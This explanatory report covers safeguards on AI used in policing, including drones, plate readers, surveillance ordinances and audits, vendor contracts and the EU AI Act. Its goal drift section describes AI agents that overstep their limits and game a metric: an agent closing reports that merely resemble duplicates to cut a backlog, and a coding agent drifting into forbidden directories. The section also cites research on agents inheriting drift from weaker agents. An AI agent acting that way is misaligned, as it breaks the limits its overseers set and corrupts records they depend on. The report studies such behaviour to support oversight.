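# Institutional safeguards for AI systems in public safety roles, and how their failures can be detected

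## What do these systems do, and how can they depart from their stated purpose?

Public safety AI is the software that police departments, fire departments and emergency call centers use to detect events, recognize vehicles and faces, forecast crime, search records, draft reports and fly drones. Most of it uses machine learning. Engineers fit a model to past examples, such as photographs of license plates, recordings of gunfire or years of crime reports, and the model classifies new cases by their similarity to those examples. American cities usually buy these systems from private companies, and a public body, often a city council or a police commission, approves each one for a particular use. A system's stated purpose is that approved use, as worded in the body's policy, contract or law.

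Institutional safeguards are the rules and routines that should keep a system to its stated purpose. They include a vote before purchase, a use policy (which sets who may use the system, for what, and how long data is kept), logs of each search, audits, review by an officer, and lawsuits. No single safeguard catches every failure, mostly because systems depart from their purpose in different ways. For example, limits on data sharing will not stop a gunshot detector from mistaking fireworks for gunfire. A camera network can read every license plate correctly and still be used for a purpose that nobody voted for.

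### What the software does

Gunshot sensors use microphones on poles and roofs to pick up loud bangs. Software calculates the location from the times at which the sound reached each microphone, and alerts police if the sound resembles gunfire. Plate readers and face recognition are used to identify vehicles and people. A plate reader photographs each passing car, converts the plate to text and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. Face recognition compares one photograph with a large collection and returns the most likely candidates. Forecasting systems produce crime maps, which mark where the software predicts offenses, or risk scores, which rank people.

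Search tools search the data that the other systems have stored. For example, an officer can enter a license plate and get the times and places where cameras recorded it. Writing tools draft police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Drones take physical action by flying through the city in response to a call or an alert.

What counts as a mistake differs among these systems, and so does how hard it is to find one. Anyone can compare a plate reader's text with the photograph. To check a gunshot alert, an officer has to go and look for shell casings or a witness, and a lack of casings doesn't prove that nobody fired. Forecasts are hard to check because departments mostly have to compare them with recorded crime, and police tend to record more crime where they patrol more. This creates a feedback loop, in which a forecast that directs patrols shapes the data people later use to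 judge it. A search tool can return an accurate result even when the search is improper, since the fault lies in the officer's reason for searching.

### One emergency call

Many departments now bring these systems together in a real-time crime center, a control room where staff watch camera feeds, plate alerts and emergency calls side by side. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* traces a call through one of them. A caller tells 911 that an angry man is in the street waving a gun. A Dallas police officer who works as a drone pilot sees the call arrive in the dispatch system, reads the details and launches a drone. It leaves the roof of a fire station less than a mile away, climbs to 400 feet and flies straight to the spot. The pilot looks at the video and radios that the man has a cellphone in his right hand and nothing in his left. The patrol officers racing to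 the scene turn off their lights and sirens.

People make nearly every judgment in this chain. Software transfers the record between screens and helps fly the aircraft, but people chose the call and decided that the object was a phone. Dallas pilots go to nearly every vehicle collision within their two-mile range and otherwise rely on experience and intuition, so an auditor has no rule to check their choices against.

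Software plays a larger role when a camera, rather than a caller, prompts the police response. San Francisco police have sent drones when license plate readers flagged a suspicious or wanted vehicle, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Here's where SFPD drones are flying the most* (2025). In those cases, software picks the target before any person looks at it, and a person then decides only whether to follow up.

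Connecting systems also lets them do things that none can do alone. San Francisco News' *Multiple Suspects Arrested For Auto, Residential Burglaries* relays a police announcement about a case from July 2026. Control-room staff noticed a car from earlier burglaries entering the city, sent a drone and alerted plainclothes officers. The driver then stopped and changed the license plates. A plate reader searching for the old number would have lost the car at that point, but the drone operator and the officers kept track of it, and police arrested three people.

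Fresno, California, has automated more of the work. Its drones can fly autonomously and lock onto a vehicle, and one trained pilot can run several at a time, as Fenley reports in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. Of the first 275 calls on which the drones helped, the department closed about 20 percent without an officer needing to respond. That seems reasonable for a traffic hazard that has cleared by itself, but it means that on some 55 calls no officer on the ground checked what the drone showed. In the Dallas case, the arriving officers could see whether the man held a phone. If no one goes to the scene, there is no ground truth (the independently established fact against which to check an output), and unless someone complains, a call closed by mistake looks the same in the records as one closed correctly.

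### Who can see what

The police department sees the most: live video, dispatch records, and the audit log, which stores who used a system, when and for what stated reason. It doesn't see everything, even about itself. Live feeds from five San Francisco police drones stood open to anyone online for roughly six months because of a misconfigured sharing link, a lapse that Wired revealed and that SFist's *Salesforce, Chris Larsen Donate $3M Each to Boost SFPD's Real-Time Investigations Center* (2026) recounts. The department says it cut the link once it found out. (This was a security failure, and none of the four departures defined further on. A system can leak while serving exactly the purpose it was bought for.)

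The vendor knows what data went into the model and how the model scored in the company's own tests, and it controls settings that the city may never inspect. Flock Safety, which also makes license plate readers, supplies the technology behind the drones in Fairfield, California. A company spokesman told KTVU, in *Fairfield police showcase drone program with ties to Flock Safety*, that its system no longer allows California agencies to share data outside the state. If that is right, the company now enforces a legal rule through a product setting. That setting is a strong safeguard while it is on, but a council member who read only the city's written policy could not tell whether it was on.

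City councils and police commissions mostly see the information that police departments give them. In San Diego, the police took their drone proposal to a Privacy Advisory Board and then needed the city council's approval, as ABC 10News reported in *San Diego Police Chief wants to use drones as first responders*. In Los Angeles, the police commission received a report that counted more than 3,000 drone deployments in 2025, mostly for emergency calls or officers' requests for help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drones join LAPD helicopters in city skies for standoffs, chases — and surveillance* (2026). Commissioners can see from that count how often the police used drones, but not whether the drones improved the outcomes of the calls.

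An auditor (a city auditor, an inspector general, or sometimes an oversight board) can check the individual entries behind the summary, provided that the law grants access and the entries contain something more useful than "investigation." Mike Katz-Lacabe of Oakland Privacy, a nonprofit that monitors the city's surveillance technology, worries that Oakland may not have anyone in that role. In *New proposal could see drones arriving before police during Oakland emergencies*, he asked CBS News whether the police would be overseeing themselves. The city's police chief promised to be open about every drone flight and the reason for it, which would help, although the department would still be recording those reasons itself.

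A court can force a department to hand over documents, but it hears one dispute at a time, and only after somebody brings a case. Sonoma County, California, began flying drones for code enforcement in 2019. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports that investigators from the American Civil Liberties Union later uncovered hundreds of warrantless searches over private yards, and that the program became the subject of a lawsuit.

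Residents can see the least of how police use drones, although they can see more than they used to. Los Angeles runs an online dashboard of drone flights. San Francisco has published logs of nearly 1,400 deployments from May 2024 through August 2025. The San Francisco Standard used them to determine that a typical deployment lasted 16 minutes, that a few lasted as long as six hours, and that police had used drones to watch Pride and the Outside Lands music festival. The number of flights in each neighborhood also closely followed the amount of reported crime there, which is consistent with police using drones as they say they do. However, residents cannot tell from a log whether the recorded reason for a flight was the real one.

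### Four departures

The examples in this part come from an invented city, Eastmere.

**Function creep** is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the stated one. Eastmere's council approves license plate readers to find stolen cars. In the second year, detectives search the stored records for witnesses to a robbery, and nobody objects. In the third year, the school district suspects that some families live outside its boundary, and a police clerk looks up where their cars are parked overnight. The readers' accuracy has not changed since the council approved them, so testing it would not reveal the new uses.

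Koops, a legal scholar, gives the fullest treatment of the idea in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analyzed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity." The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so identifying creep requires a baseline. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. Looking up a family's sleeping arrangements is a different activity from looking for a stolen car, even if the two queries look similar on the screen. The change happens "imperceptibly" because each step resembles a little more of the same. It is contestable because the public has not yet had the debate that a change of kind requires. Koops also uses this last point to distinguish function creep from innovation, since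 even a good new use is creep if nobody has properly acknowledged it as new.

By that test, an openly announced expansion is not function creep. Los Angeles police used to reserve drones for a narrow set of incidents, mostly barricaded suspects and bomb threats, and now send them to ordinary emergency calls. The department announced this large change as a pilot program and reported on it to the commission. The same department's drone flights over the "No Kings" protests, reported by The Intercept, may be function creep, depending on what the policy allowed. A clearer case is San Francisco, where police let out-of-state agencies search the city's license plate data for federal immigration investigations, which The San Francisco Standard reported was illegal. In the software, a search for that purpose can look the same as a search for a stolen car.

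*Function creep and privacy*, a work in the archive of the Dutch justice ministry's research center, describes the two usual ways function creep happens. Someone adds a function to an existing system, or links the system or its data to another system with a different function. Control rooms are built to link systems, so the second way deserves more attention than it gets.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, disputes that creep is a departure. He argues that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing, so calling each new use "creep" treats normal operation as an exception. On this view, the interesting question is who defined the purpose. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* offers some support from the legal side, finding that reuse of personal data is one of the main reasons police adopt data-driven methods. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz quotes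 it, is to assess systems regularly and, where the use has changed, either argue openly that the change fits the system's purpose or adjust it.

Kornweitz is probably right about how common repurposing is, but a written purpose is still useful because an auditor can compare it with the logs. His question about who defines the purpose does expose a weakness, since police can propose a very broad one. According to CalMatters, the policy that San Francisco police put to their commission in October 2026 would permit drones for "public safety response," investigations, training and "community outreach." It prohibits random general surveillance, but very little else could count as creep under a purpose that wide. In Fresno, a police lieutenant told Fenley that the drones' loudspeakers are handy for clearing unhoused people from private property. Whether that use is creep depends entirely on the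 purpose the city wrote down beforehand.

**Proxy failure** occurs when a system does well on the quantity it measures or optimizes without serving its stated purpose. Eastmere buys drones to reduce injuries in emergencies, and it reports how long the first unit takes to arrive. Pilots learn to favor calls close to the launch sites. The average arrival time falls from seven minutes to two, but people get hurt as often as before.

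In the standard example, a city paid rat catchers for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people set up rat farms (University of Bonn, 2023). *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a general risk in any system that pursues a goal, because tying rewards to an imperfect measure creates pressure that pushes the measure away from what it stood for. A measure under pressure need not become useless, according to the University of Bonn interview about the research, though critics of police statistics tend to leave this out.

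A proxy can also be wrong from the start, even if nobody games it. Kornweitz describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that scored patients' health risks using the cost of their past care as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software rated them healthier than equally sick white patients.

Police drone programs mostly publish proxy measures. Fresno, for example, counted 148 calls on which pilots spotted a person or vehicle of interest before officers arrived. This is a sensible thing to count, but it shows little about how those calls ended. Citywide crime is closer to the programs' purpose, but changes in it are much harder to attribute to any one tool. San Francisco police told KTVU, in *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), that crime fell 25 percent in 2025 and that drones play a huge part in reducing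 it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that crime also rises and falls in cities without large drone programs. The drop in crime is consistent with both accounts, so it can't establish whether drones contributed.

**Data drift** is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a once-adequate model wrong. Eastmere's gunshot detector works well for two years. Then a freight yard opens nearby, and the clang of coupling railcars, which was rare in the model's training recordings, sets off alerts every night, even though the software hasn't changed. In a subtler form of drift, the inputs look much the same but their meaning changes. If residents of one district stop reporting car break-ins because reporting never leads to anything, a crime map built on those reports will show the district as safe.

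**Goal drift** is an AI agent's departure, over a long task, from the goal it was given. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with little or no approval of each step, so a plate reader cannot drift in this sense. Suppose Eastmere sets an agent to work overnight on non-urgent reports, with instructions to merge duplicates and leave everything else open. Supervisors repeatedly send it messages complaining about the backlog. By four in the morning, the agent is reducing the backlog by closing reports that merely resemble one another. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that may change only certain files but gradually moves into forbidden directories. Evidence for goal drift so far comes mainly from simulations. In one such study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found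 that newer models mostly held to their goal under pressure but often adopted the drift of a weaker agent whose work they took over.

### Never worked, stopped working, works for something else

Only some of these departures are faults in the software. In function creep, the model may work perfectly while the institution changes how it uses the results, which retraining cannot fix. In proxy failure, the software may do exactly what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing or the department chose the wrong thing to count. Data drift does make the outputs wrong, but because conditions on the streets have changed. Goal drift is the only case in which the system's own behavior changes while its instructions stay the same.

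When someone tells a council that the gunshot detection system is failing, they could mean one of three things. The sensors may never have been able to tell gunfire from fireworks. Strictly, such a system hasn't departed from its purpose, because it never served it, and the remedy is to end the contract and to test before buying next time. The sensors may have worked until the freight yard opened, in which case somebody needs to recalibrate them. Or they may still work, but detectives have started using the microphones to listen to conversations on the sidewalk. Better accuracy would make that problem worse, and it is up to the council to decide whether to allow this use.

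Vendors and critics often confuse misuse of a system with its failure to work. A vendor may answer a complaint about misuse with an accuracy figure, and a critic may treat proof of misuse as evidence that the system doesn't work. If a city keeps no record of a system's accuracy at the time of approval, it will later be unable to tell whether the system stopped working or never worked.

| Departure | Evidence it would leave | Who is likely to hold it |
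|---|---|---|
| Function creep | Users, search reasons or kinds of flight in the log that the use policy does not list; new links to other agencies' data | Police department and vendor |
| Proxy failure | The reported figure improves while a separate measure of the purpose (injuries, solved cases) stays flat or worsens | Police hold the reported figure; hospitals, courts or researchers may hold the other |
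| Data drift | Errors against ground truth rise above the level at approval; the mix of inputs changes | Vendor and police, if anyone checks outputs against facts |
| Goal drift | A step-by-step record in which the agent's actions part from instructions that nobody changed | Whoever runs the agent, often the vendor |

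## Who must approve a system before a city uses it, and how well does approval work?

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires public disclosure and a vote before a city acquires or uses surveillance technology. Without one, a camera contract may reach the council among dozens of other purchases, with little information beyond its price. San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019, and the city's Controller has since audited how departments follow it, so the evidence of what a vote accomplishes is unusually good there.

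### San Francisco's ordinance, step by step

San Francisco's surveillance technology ordinance covers devices and software meant to collect or process information that someone could link to a person or group. The Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments*, passed in December 2024, list examples such as plate readers, gunshot detectors, face recognition and software that forecasts crime. They also list exclusions, including police dispatch, 911 and records management systems. An AI model that sorts emergency calls or drafts police reports could therefore be exempt from approval if the city treats it as part of an excluded system.

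Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department needs a vote of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before it seeks money for a surveillance technology, acquires or borrows one, or agrees to share one with an outside body. It also needs a vote before it uses one of its existing systems for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that the approved policy does not specify. This last requirement is meant to prevent function creep, but in practice it depends on the department recognizing that a use is new and requesting a hearing on its own initiative.

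San Francisco's approval process starts with a questionnaire that determines whether an item counts as surveillance technology, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office report *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). If it does, the department writes an impact report covering how the technology works, where it may be deployed, what it costs, whether a vendor will hold the data, how it could affect civil liberties, and what happened when other governments tried it.

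The department next writes a use policy, a task that belonged to the city's Committee on Information Technology until the December 2024 amendments. The committee holds a public hearing and recommends that the board adopt, change or reject the policy. The department must post both documents at least 30 days before the board first considers them. The board can approve the policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil liberties. Like any other city ordinance, the policy becomes law after two board votes and the mayor's signature.

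After approval, the department must periodically report to the board on how it used the technology, what complaints it received, and whether the technology achieved its purpose. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department can use the technology without a vote, but it must stop within seven days and report to the board within 60 days.

Finally, people affected by a violation can sue, but they must first give the city written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. A nonprofit called Secure Justice wrote to the police about missing policies in June 2023 and started legal action in July 2024.

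### What the auditors found

The Controller's audit, published in October 2025, tested whether departments had followed these steps. Auditors picked 11 of the 22 departments that had approved policies and traced one technology in each through the approval process. They also checked the 2022 and 2023 annual reports for one technology in each of 12 departments with policies dating from 2021. Both groups of departments were convenience samples, so their failure rates can't be generalized to the whole city. The auditors checked procedure by reading documents and interviewing staff. Their listed methods did not include searching usage logs for misuse or testing whether any system was accurate.

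They found that 31 technologies in use before the ordinance passed still had no approved policy. The police held 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The committee blamed short staffing and the pandemic, which is believable because it had one full-time employee for the whole ordinance and no new funding.

The ordinance also gives departments little incentive to submit policies for older technologies, because they can keep using them until the board approves or denies a policy. Departments originally faced a 180-day deadline, which could be extended. The December 2024 amendments replaced the deadline with a public list, updated every six months, of technologies that still lack a policy.

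That list has not sped up approvals so far. In its *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026), the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology counted 37 technologies in use without an approved policy as of March 1, 2026. The Board of Supervisors had approved no policies in the preceding six months. A tool that extracts data from computers and cell phones went through the committee's advisory board in June 2023 and was still waiting for the supervisors almost three years later.

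By a count of the committee's tables, the police account for 26 of the 37 unapproved technologies and only three of the 93 approved ones. The rise from the auditors' 31 to 37 probably reflects different counting, since the committee counts public Wi-Fi eight times, once for each department, and says that everything on the list predates the ordinance. More than a third of the approved technologies are social media tools, such as the Arts Commission's Hootsuite account. The board has given much of its attention to software that most residents would not think of as surveillance, while police phone-extraction tools and biometric databases still await approval. But the police backlog also includes a camera that slides under a door, which does not seem to need the same paperwork as a fingerprint system.

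The auditors also found that no single body checks whether departments comply. The board relies on departments to report both complaints about a technology and emergency uses of it. The police had posted six emergency reports, two of them late, by eight and 45 days. No other department had posted any, and the auditors could not tell whether the others had had no emergencies or had not reported them.

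Departments filed all 12 annual reports on time, but some were nearly empty. The Fire Department's report on its drones said only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The police report on gunshot detection gave the number of alerts but did not analyze how many were correct. A supervisor could not tell from these reports whether a system was serving its purpose or had stopped serving it. Filing on time therefore did not show that the reports were useful.

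State law bars California cities from interfering with the sheriff's investigations or the district attorney's prosecutions, so those two offices can exempt themselves from the ordinance by letter. The sheriff has exempted 22 technologies and the district attorney 26. As a result, the ordinance covers GPS tracking by the police and the probation departments but not by the sheriff. The ordinance also puts a device that anonymously counts visitors entering a park through the same process as a drone that could recognize faces.

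### The changes of 2024

Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, exempted body-worn cameras, public safety cameras and the drones that police use in vehicle pursuits from the ordinance. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, the police chief now decides where public safety cameras go after holding community meetings. Proposition E also lets the police try any new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy, and keep using it afterward unless the board votes it down.

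There was a reasonable case for this. An earlier audit had already found the ordinance burdensome, and some of its steps duplicated what the board does with every ordinance. A trial also produces local evidence, whereas an impact report written before purchase must rely on the vendor's claims and other cities' experience. Police also cite falling crime. An officer told KTVU that crime had fallen a further 20 percent in 2026. It had dropped 25 percent the year before, but neither figure can show what the new tools contributed.

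The trial year lets the police keep using a new system if the board does nothing, whereas before Proposition E they could not use one until the board approved it. This matters because the board approved no policies in the six months to March 2026. Proposition E also does not require the department to publish what it learned from a trial, which would have been the best reason for having one. The police are currently trying out a system that the committee's inventory describes only as "Video Analytics with AI."

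The board itself made a second set of changes in the December 2024 amendments. Departments now file one combined report every two years instead of a yearly report on each technology. They no longer have to report how often they shared data with outside bodies, who received it and on what legal basis. This was a poor requirement to drop in a city where out-of-state agencies had searched license plate data for federal immigration investigations. But departments must now describe every violation of a use policy, with its date and location, which is more useful than the general description required before.

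Some individual policies carry stricter duties. The policy that lets police watch live video from privately owned cameras requires them to report to the Police Commission twice a year. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Non-City Entity Surveillance Camera Policy* report (2026) lists 11 requests and 10 arrests for the first half of 2026. The low number of requests suggests that police do not use the power routinely. The totals don't show whether each request followed the policy, but there are few enough requests for the commission to check each one.

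### Matching the review to the risk

The auditors' main recommendation was that San Francisco copy San Jose, which bases its level of review on risk. San Jose's Digital Privacy Office considers how a proposed use could affect people, how sensitive and identifying the data is, and whether people get notice or give consent. A low-risk use, such as anonymous counts to improve an intersection, needs no plan. A medium-risk use needs a written plan, which the office posts for public comment. A high-risk use also needs in-person meetings with residents and a review by the city manager and the council.

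San Jose follows up after approval, too. For 2023, the privacy office reported that it had checked access logs and accuracy for both the gunshot detectors and the plate readers. Its gunshot report sorted 270 alerts into outcomes:

| Period in 2023 | False alerts | Confirmed gunfire | Duplicates | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 25 to July 7 | 42 | 61 | 6 | 20 |
| July 8 to Dec. 31 | 9 | 111 | 4 | 17 |

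The share of false alerts fell from about 33 percent to about 6 percent. The table doesn't include a reason for the drop or a figure for gunshots that the sensors missed. Still, it gives the council a baseline, so the council would notice if false alerts climbed back to a third next year. San Francisco's count of alerts doesn't show whether the detector is getting better or worse.

The auditors learned about San Jose from its handbook, reports and staff, so their account is close to the city's own description of itself. Tiers also have a weakness, because someone has to assign them before anyone has used the system. If an update later adds face recognition to a people counter, its low rating will be wrong but will still spare it from scrutiny. Staffing may also explain some of San Jose's better performance, since it had four full-time privacy employees and one part-timer, while San Francisco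 had one.

San Francisco's supervisors rejected the recommendation. They replied that the committee already followed a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city, for consistency, treats all surveillance technologies as having risk. These two statements are hard to reconcile. The city administrator accepted the other five recommendations, and in September 2025 formally named the committee as the body that sets standards for the ordinance.

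Cities also differ in who reviews proposals. All the members of San Francisco's advisory board on privacy and surveillance are city employees. Oakland has a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents, who examine proposals before the council votes. Its advice does not bind the council, but a public hearing can still affect the conditions for approval. According to Berkeley's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), Oakland approved its contract with Flock Safety by 7 votes to 1, and only after significant amendments.

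### New York's disclosure without a vote

In New York City, by contrast, the POST Act (the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act) of 2020 requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for the technologies they use, but doesn't require city council approval. The police department writes these policies and takes public comments on them, according to its NYPD *POST Act* page. Instead of a council vote, the act provides for an annual audit by the Department of Investigation, the city's corruption watchdog.

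The first audit, in November 2022, found that the police had largely complied but had used vague language. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* pointed out that the police might therefore be able to deploy something new, such as the Digidog robot, without informing City Hall. The second audit, in May 2024, looked at five technologies introduced during 2023. According to the NYC Department of Investigation, these were Digidog, a security robot, a GPS tracker, a mobile biometric app and an augmented reality app.

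*Summary of DOI's 2023 report on five new NYPD surveillance technologies* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025) reports that the investigators objected this time to the police putting distinct technologies under a single policy. They argued that each technology needs its own policy unless it is substantially similar to another, because grouping can shield a technology from scrutiny. A policy that already covers many technologies, like one with a broad stated purpose, leaves the police with less to announce.

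A third report, in December 2024, found that police had flown more drones without following the proper procedure for supervision or the department's own chain of command, according to amNewYork. A council vote at the time of purchase would probably not have caught this, because the problem arose later, in how officers ran the program.

The New York audits have caught real failures, but they can't cover everything. In February 2025, Jocelyn Strauber, then the commissioner of investigation, told the city council that the police had about three dozen policies covering more than 80 technologies, and that auditing compliance with all of them each year was "not feasible." She said her office would concentrate on those of greatest public concern, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits*. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but the public tends to worry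 most about robots and drones. A routine search tool that officers use every day may be more prone to function creep, yet attract no public concern. Auditing a few of the remaining technologies at random each year would help, because no unit could then be sure of avoiding an audit.

The newest report suggests that even the narrower plan is hard to keep up. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), released by the NYC Department of Investigation in April, lists work through the end of 2025 but no POST Act assessment for that year. The closest is an October 2025 update on the police's Criminal Group Database, which found that the database's use policy needed revision and should name the outside agencies that may receive the data. The police accepted all 13 new recommendations in January 2026.

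Across all subjects since 2015, the police have fully implemented 159 of 275 recommendations, or 58 percent, and rejected 47. The department's press release gives a figure of more than 75 percent, which includes recommendations the police have only partly implemented or have agreed to in principle.

### One vote for each product

Every law described so far treats a technology as a fixed, named item that a department describes and a public body then considers. But a vendor can add a feature to software after the vote, and several products can become one system when they share a screen.

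Officials may vote on a technology without knowing that it relies on an algorithm. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined whether Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance reached algorithmic systems. The ordinance covered a number of them, although it was not written to do so. But in notable cases, city employees did not identify the technologies they were describing as relying on algorithms or machine learning. A council could then approve a camera without discussing the model that interprets its pictures or asking how often that model is wrong.

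San Francisco's ordinance covers hidden features in one case, face recognition. Before buying a product with face recognition built in, a department must state in writing that it isn't buying the product for that function and that no version without it is available. It must then certify every year that it complies with the restrictions. A similar certificate for other features would take little work to produce, but it would depend on the department knowing what its software can do.

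Berkeley, California, ran into both problems in 2026. Its police already had 52 Flock plate readers under a contract due to expire that July, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026). They asked the council to renew the contract and to add drones, 16 fixed cameras and search software from Flock. They also wanted live video from private cameras whose owners agreed to share it. KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion* put the package at $2 million. Police said the plate readers had transformed how they fight crime, as The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reported, and city staff noted that Flock's prices met or beat those of a purchasing consortium.

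The Police Accountability Board, the city's civilian oversight body, responded in March 2026 with a letter about the whole package. It acknowledged that a single platform has operational benefits. But the police had prepared an assessment for each product, and as far as the board knew, nobody had assessed what the products could do together. The combined system could recognize a license plate, bring up video from the surrounding cameras and send a drone to follow the car, all on one screen, and the board wrote that it could do this automatically.

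Connecting these products creates a capability that none of them has alone. With plate readers alone, an officer has to decide what to do about an alert. Once a drone can respond to the same alert, a misread plate may put an aircraft over the wrong family's car within a minute or two. The separate assessments would have had no reason to consider this, because each covered only one product.

The board cited another city, Mountain View, as an example of a feature being added after the vote. Police there discovered that Flock had turned on a "nationwide" setting without telling them, which gave federal agencies access to local license plate data. A statewide search feature had also been on at 29 of the city's 30 cameras since installation. Over more than a year, more than 250 California agencies used it to run about 600,000 unauthorized searches, and nobody was reading the logs that recorded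 them. The police chief shut the cameras down in February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

A rule requiring a new vote for a new use probably would not have stopped this. The Mountain View police had not decided to do anything new, so they had nothing to bring to the council. The change was in the vendor's settings, and the new users were other agencies.

On May 7, 2026, after hearing 156 speakers, Berkeley's council voted 8 to 1 not to go ahead with the full Flock agreement (Berkeley City Council, 2026). It voted 5 to 4 to extend the plate readers for 12 months, at a cost of up to $200,000, and to ask for competing bids on every part of the package and on integrating the parts. The council did not order the combined assessment that the board had asked for, but it did approve amended policies for drones and fixed cameras. Those rules will be in place when the bids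 arrive, which is better than writing them to fit a product the city has already bought.

By the end of June, staff had returned with a proposal for software that would search dispatch records, police reports, plate data, camera footage and drone data at once. The software, described in the City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026), would not collect any data itself, and under a narrower ordinance that might have been a reason not to review it. Staff proposed giving it its own use policy. If that policy conflicted with the policy for a connected system, the more protective one would apply. Bidders would also have to identify any action their system can take without a person authorizing it in real time.

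This addresses much of the board's objection, but the software may also connect to "any future surveillance technology approved by Council." If the council later approved a new type of sensor, for example, that vote would also add the sensor's data to the search tool, even if nobody mentioned it at the hearing. The proposal requires the annual report to list every connected source, so the council could at least find out afterward.

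### What the contract decides

A use policy binds the police, but it binds the vendor only if the contract repeats its terms. Berkeley's board received the proposed Flock contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to review it. The board found several provisions that the police had not disclosed in any report to the council.

| Subject | Flock's proposed terms for Berkeley | What the board asked for |
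|---|---|---|
| Data | The city owns its data, but Flock gets a permanent license to use anonymized data | The license ends with the contract, and Flock certifies that it has deleted everything |
| New features | Flock may make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive, without consent | Written consent before any change to access, sharing or search |
| Sale of the company | The contract passes to the buyer without the city's consent | Prior written consent |
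| Leaving early | The city must prove a material breach, which Flock then has 30 days to fix | A right to leave on reasonable notice |
| Liability | Capped at the last 12 months of fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program | A higher cap, and minimum penalties that fall outside it |

Of these, the clause on new features matters most for keeping a system to its stated purpose, since it governs the one kind of change the city may never see. The board called the upgrade clause the mechanism behind the silent activations in Mountain View and elsewhere. That may be right, but the board quoted the clause from Berkeley's draft, and other cities' contracts may be worded differently. Flock also has a fair argument for some freedom to make changes, because a company that runs one service for thousands of customers can't wait for each council to approve a security patch. The board's amendment allowed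 for this by requiring consent only for changes to who can see or search the data.

The anonymized data covered by the license can still identify a driver, because the times and places where a car appeared can show where its driver lives and works, and few people share both. A permanent license would also let the company develop new products from Berkeley's data after the city stopped using its system, and city audits would not cover that use.

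The contract also needs to include audit access, because the vendor stores the logs. The board wanted the police to review them at least monthly. Under the June proposal for the search software, reviewers would check a sample of searches twice a year to confirm that each had a valid case number and an authorized user. At that rate, a setting like Mountain View's could stay on for six months before anyone checked. The council also asked for a clause requiring vendors to tell the city about any request for its data, including subpoenas, as far as the law allows.

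Penalties determine whether a vendor loses money by breaking these promises. A liability cap of one year's fees is common in commercial software, where the usual harm is an outage. It fits poorly when outside agencies search residents' movements, because the people harmed aren't the customer. Berkeley's council told its negotiators to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation, more than the whole price of the 12-month extension. It is unclear whether a vendor would agree to that. The council also asked staff to write a violation and termination clause into the surveillance ordinance, so that the city would not have to negotiate one each time. San Diego's ordinance already has a section on contracts, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *TRUST Ordinance Compliance Guide* (2026).

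The board reminded the council that a city has the most leverage before it signs. Once officers have built their routines around a platform, leaving means new hardware, retraining and moving years of data. A short contract preserves some of that leverage. Berkeley's extension ends after 12 months, and the council must receive an assessment at least 30 days before then of whether the plate readers work and whether the police have complied with the rules. Unlike San Francisco's trial year, the extension expires if the council does nothing, so the police have to come back with evidence if they want it renewed.

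## What do national and state laws require of police who use AI?

Unlike Berkeley's rules, which cover only one city, national and state laws apply to every police force in their jurisdiction. They vary even more than local ordinances do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but most of those that affect police don't apply until December 2027. In Britain, the leading court case was decided under older laws about privacy, data protection and equality. The US government has rules for its own agencies and leaves the regulation of city police mostly to the states.

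### What European police may not do

The AI Act regulates both the provider of a system, usually the company that developed it, and the deployer, here the police force using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Article 5 contains the outright bans.

One ban covers predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on personality traits or on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone). Police may still use software to support an officer's assessment that someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The word "solely" leaves police a lot of room. A score computed from a man's age, address and friends would be illegal, but one that also used facts about a specific offense might not be. The ban normally wouldn't cover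 a map of streets where burglaries seem likely, because it applies to predictions about people.

Another ban stops anyone from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or from security cameras.

The best-known ban is on live face recognition, which the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. Police may not use it in publicly accessible spaces, except in a few situations. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of mobile cameras that police install in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

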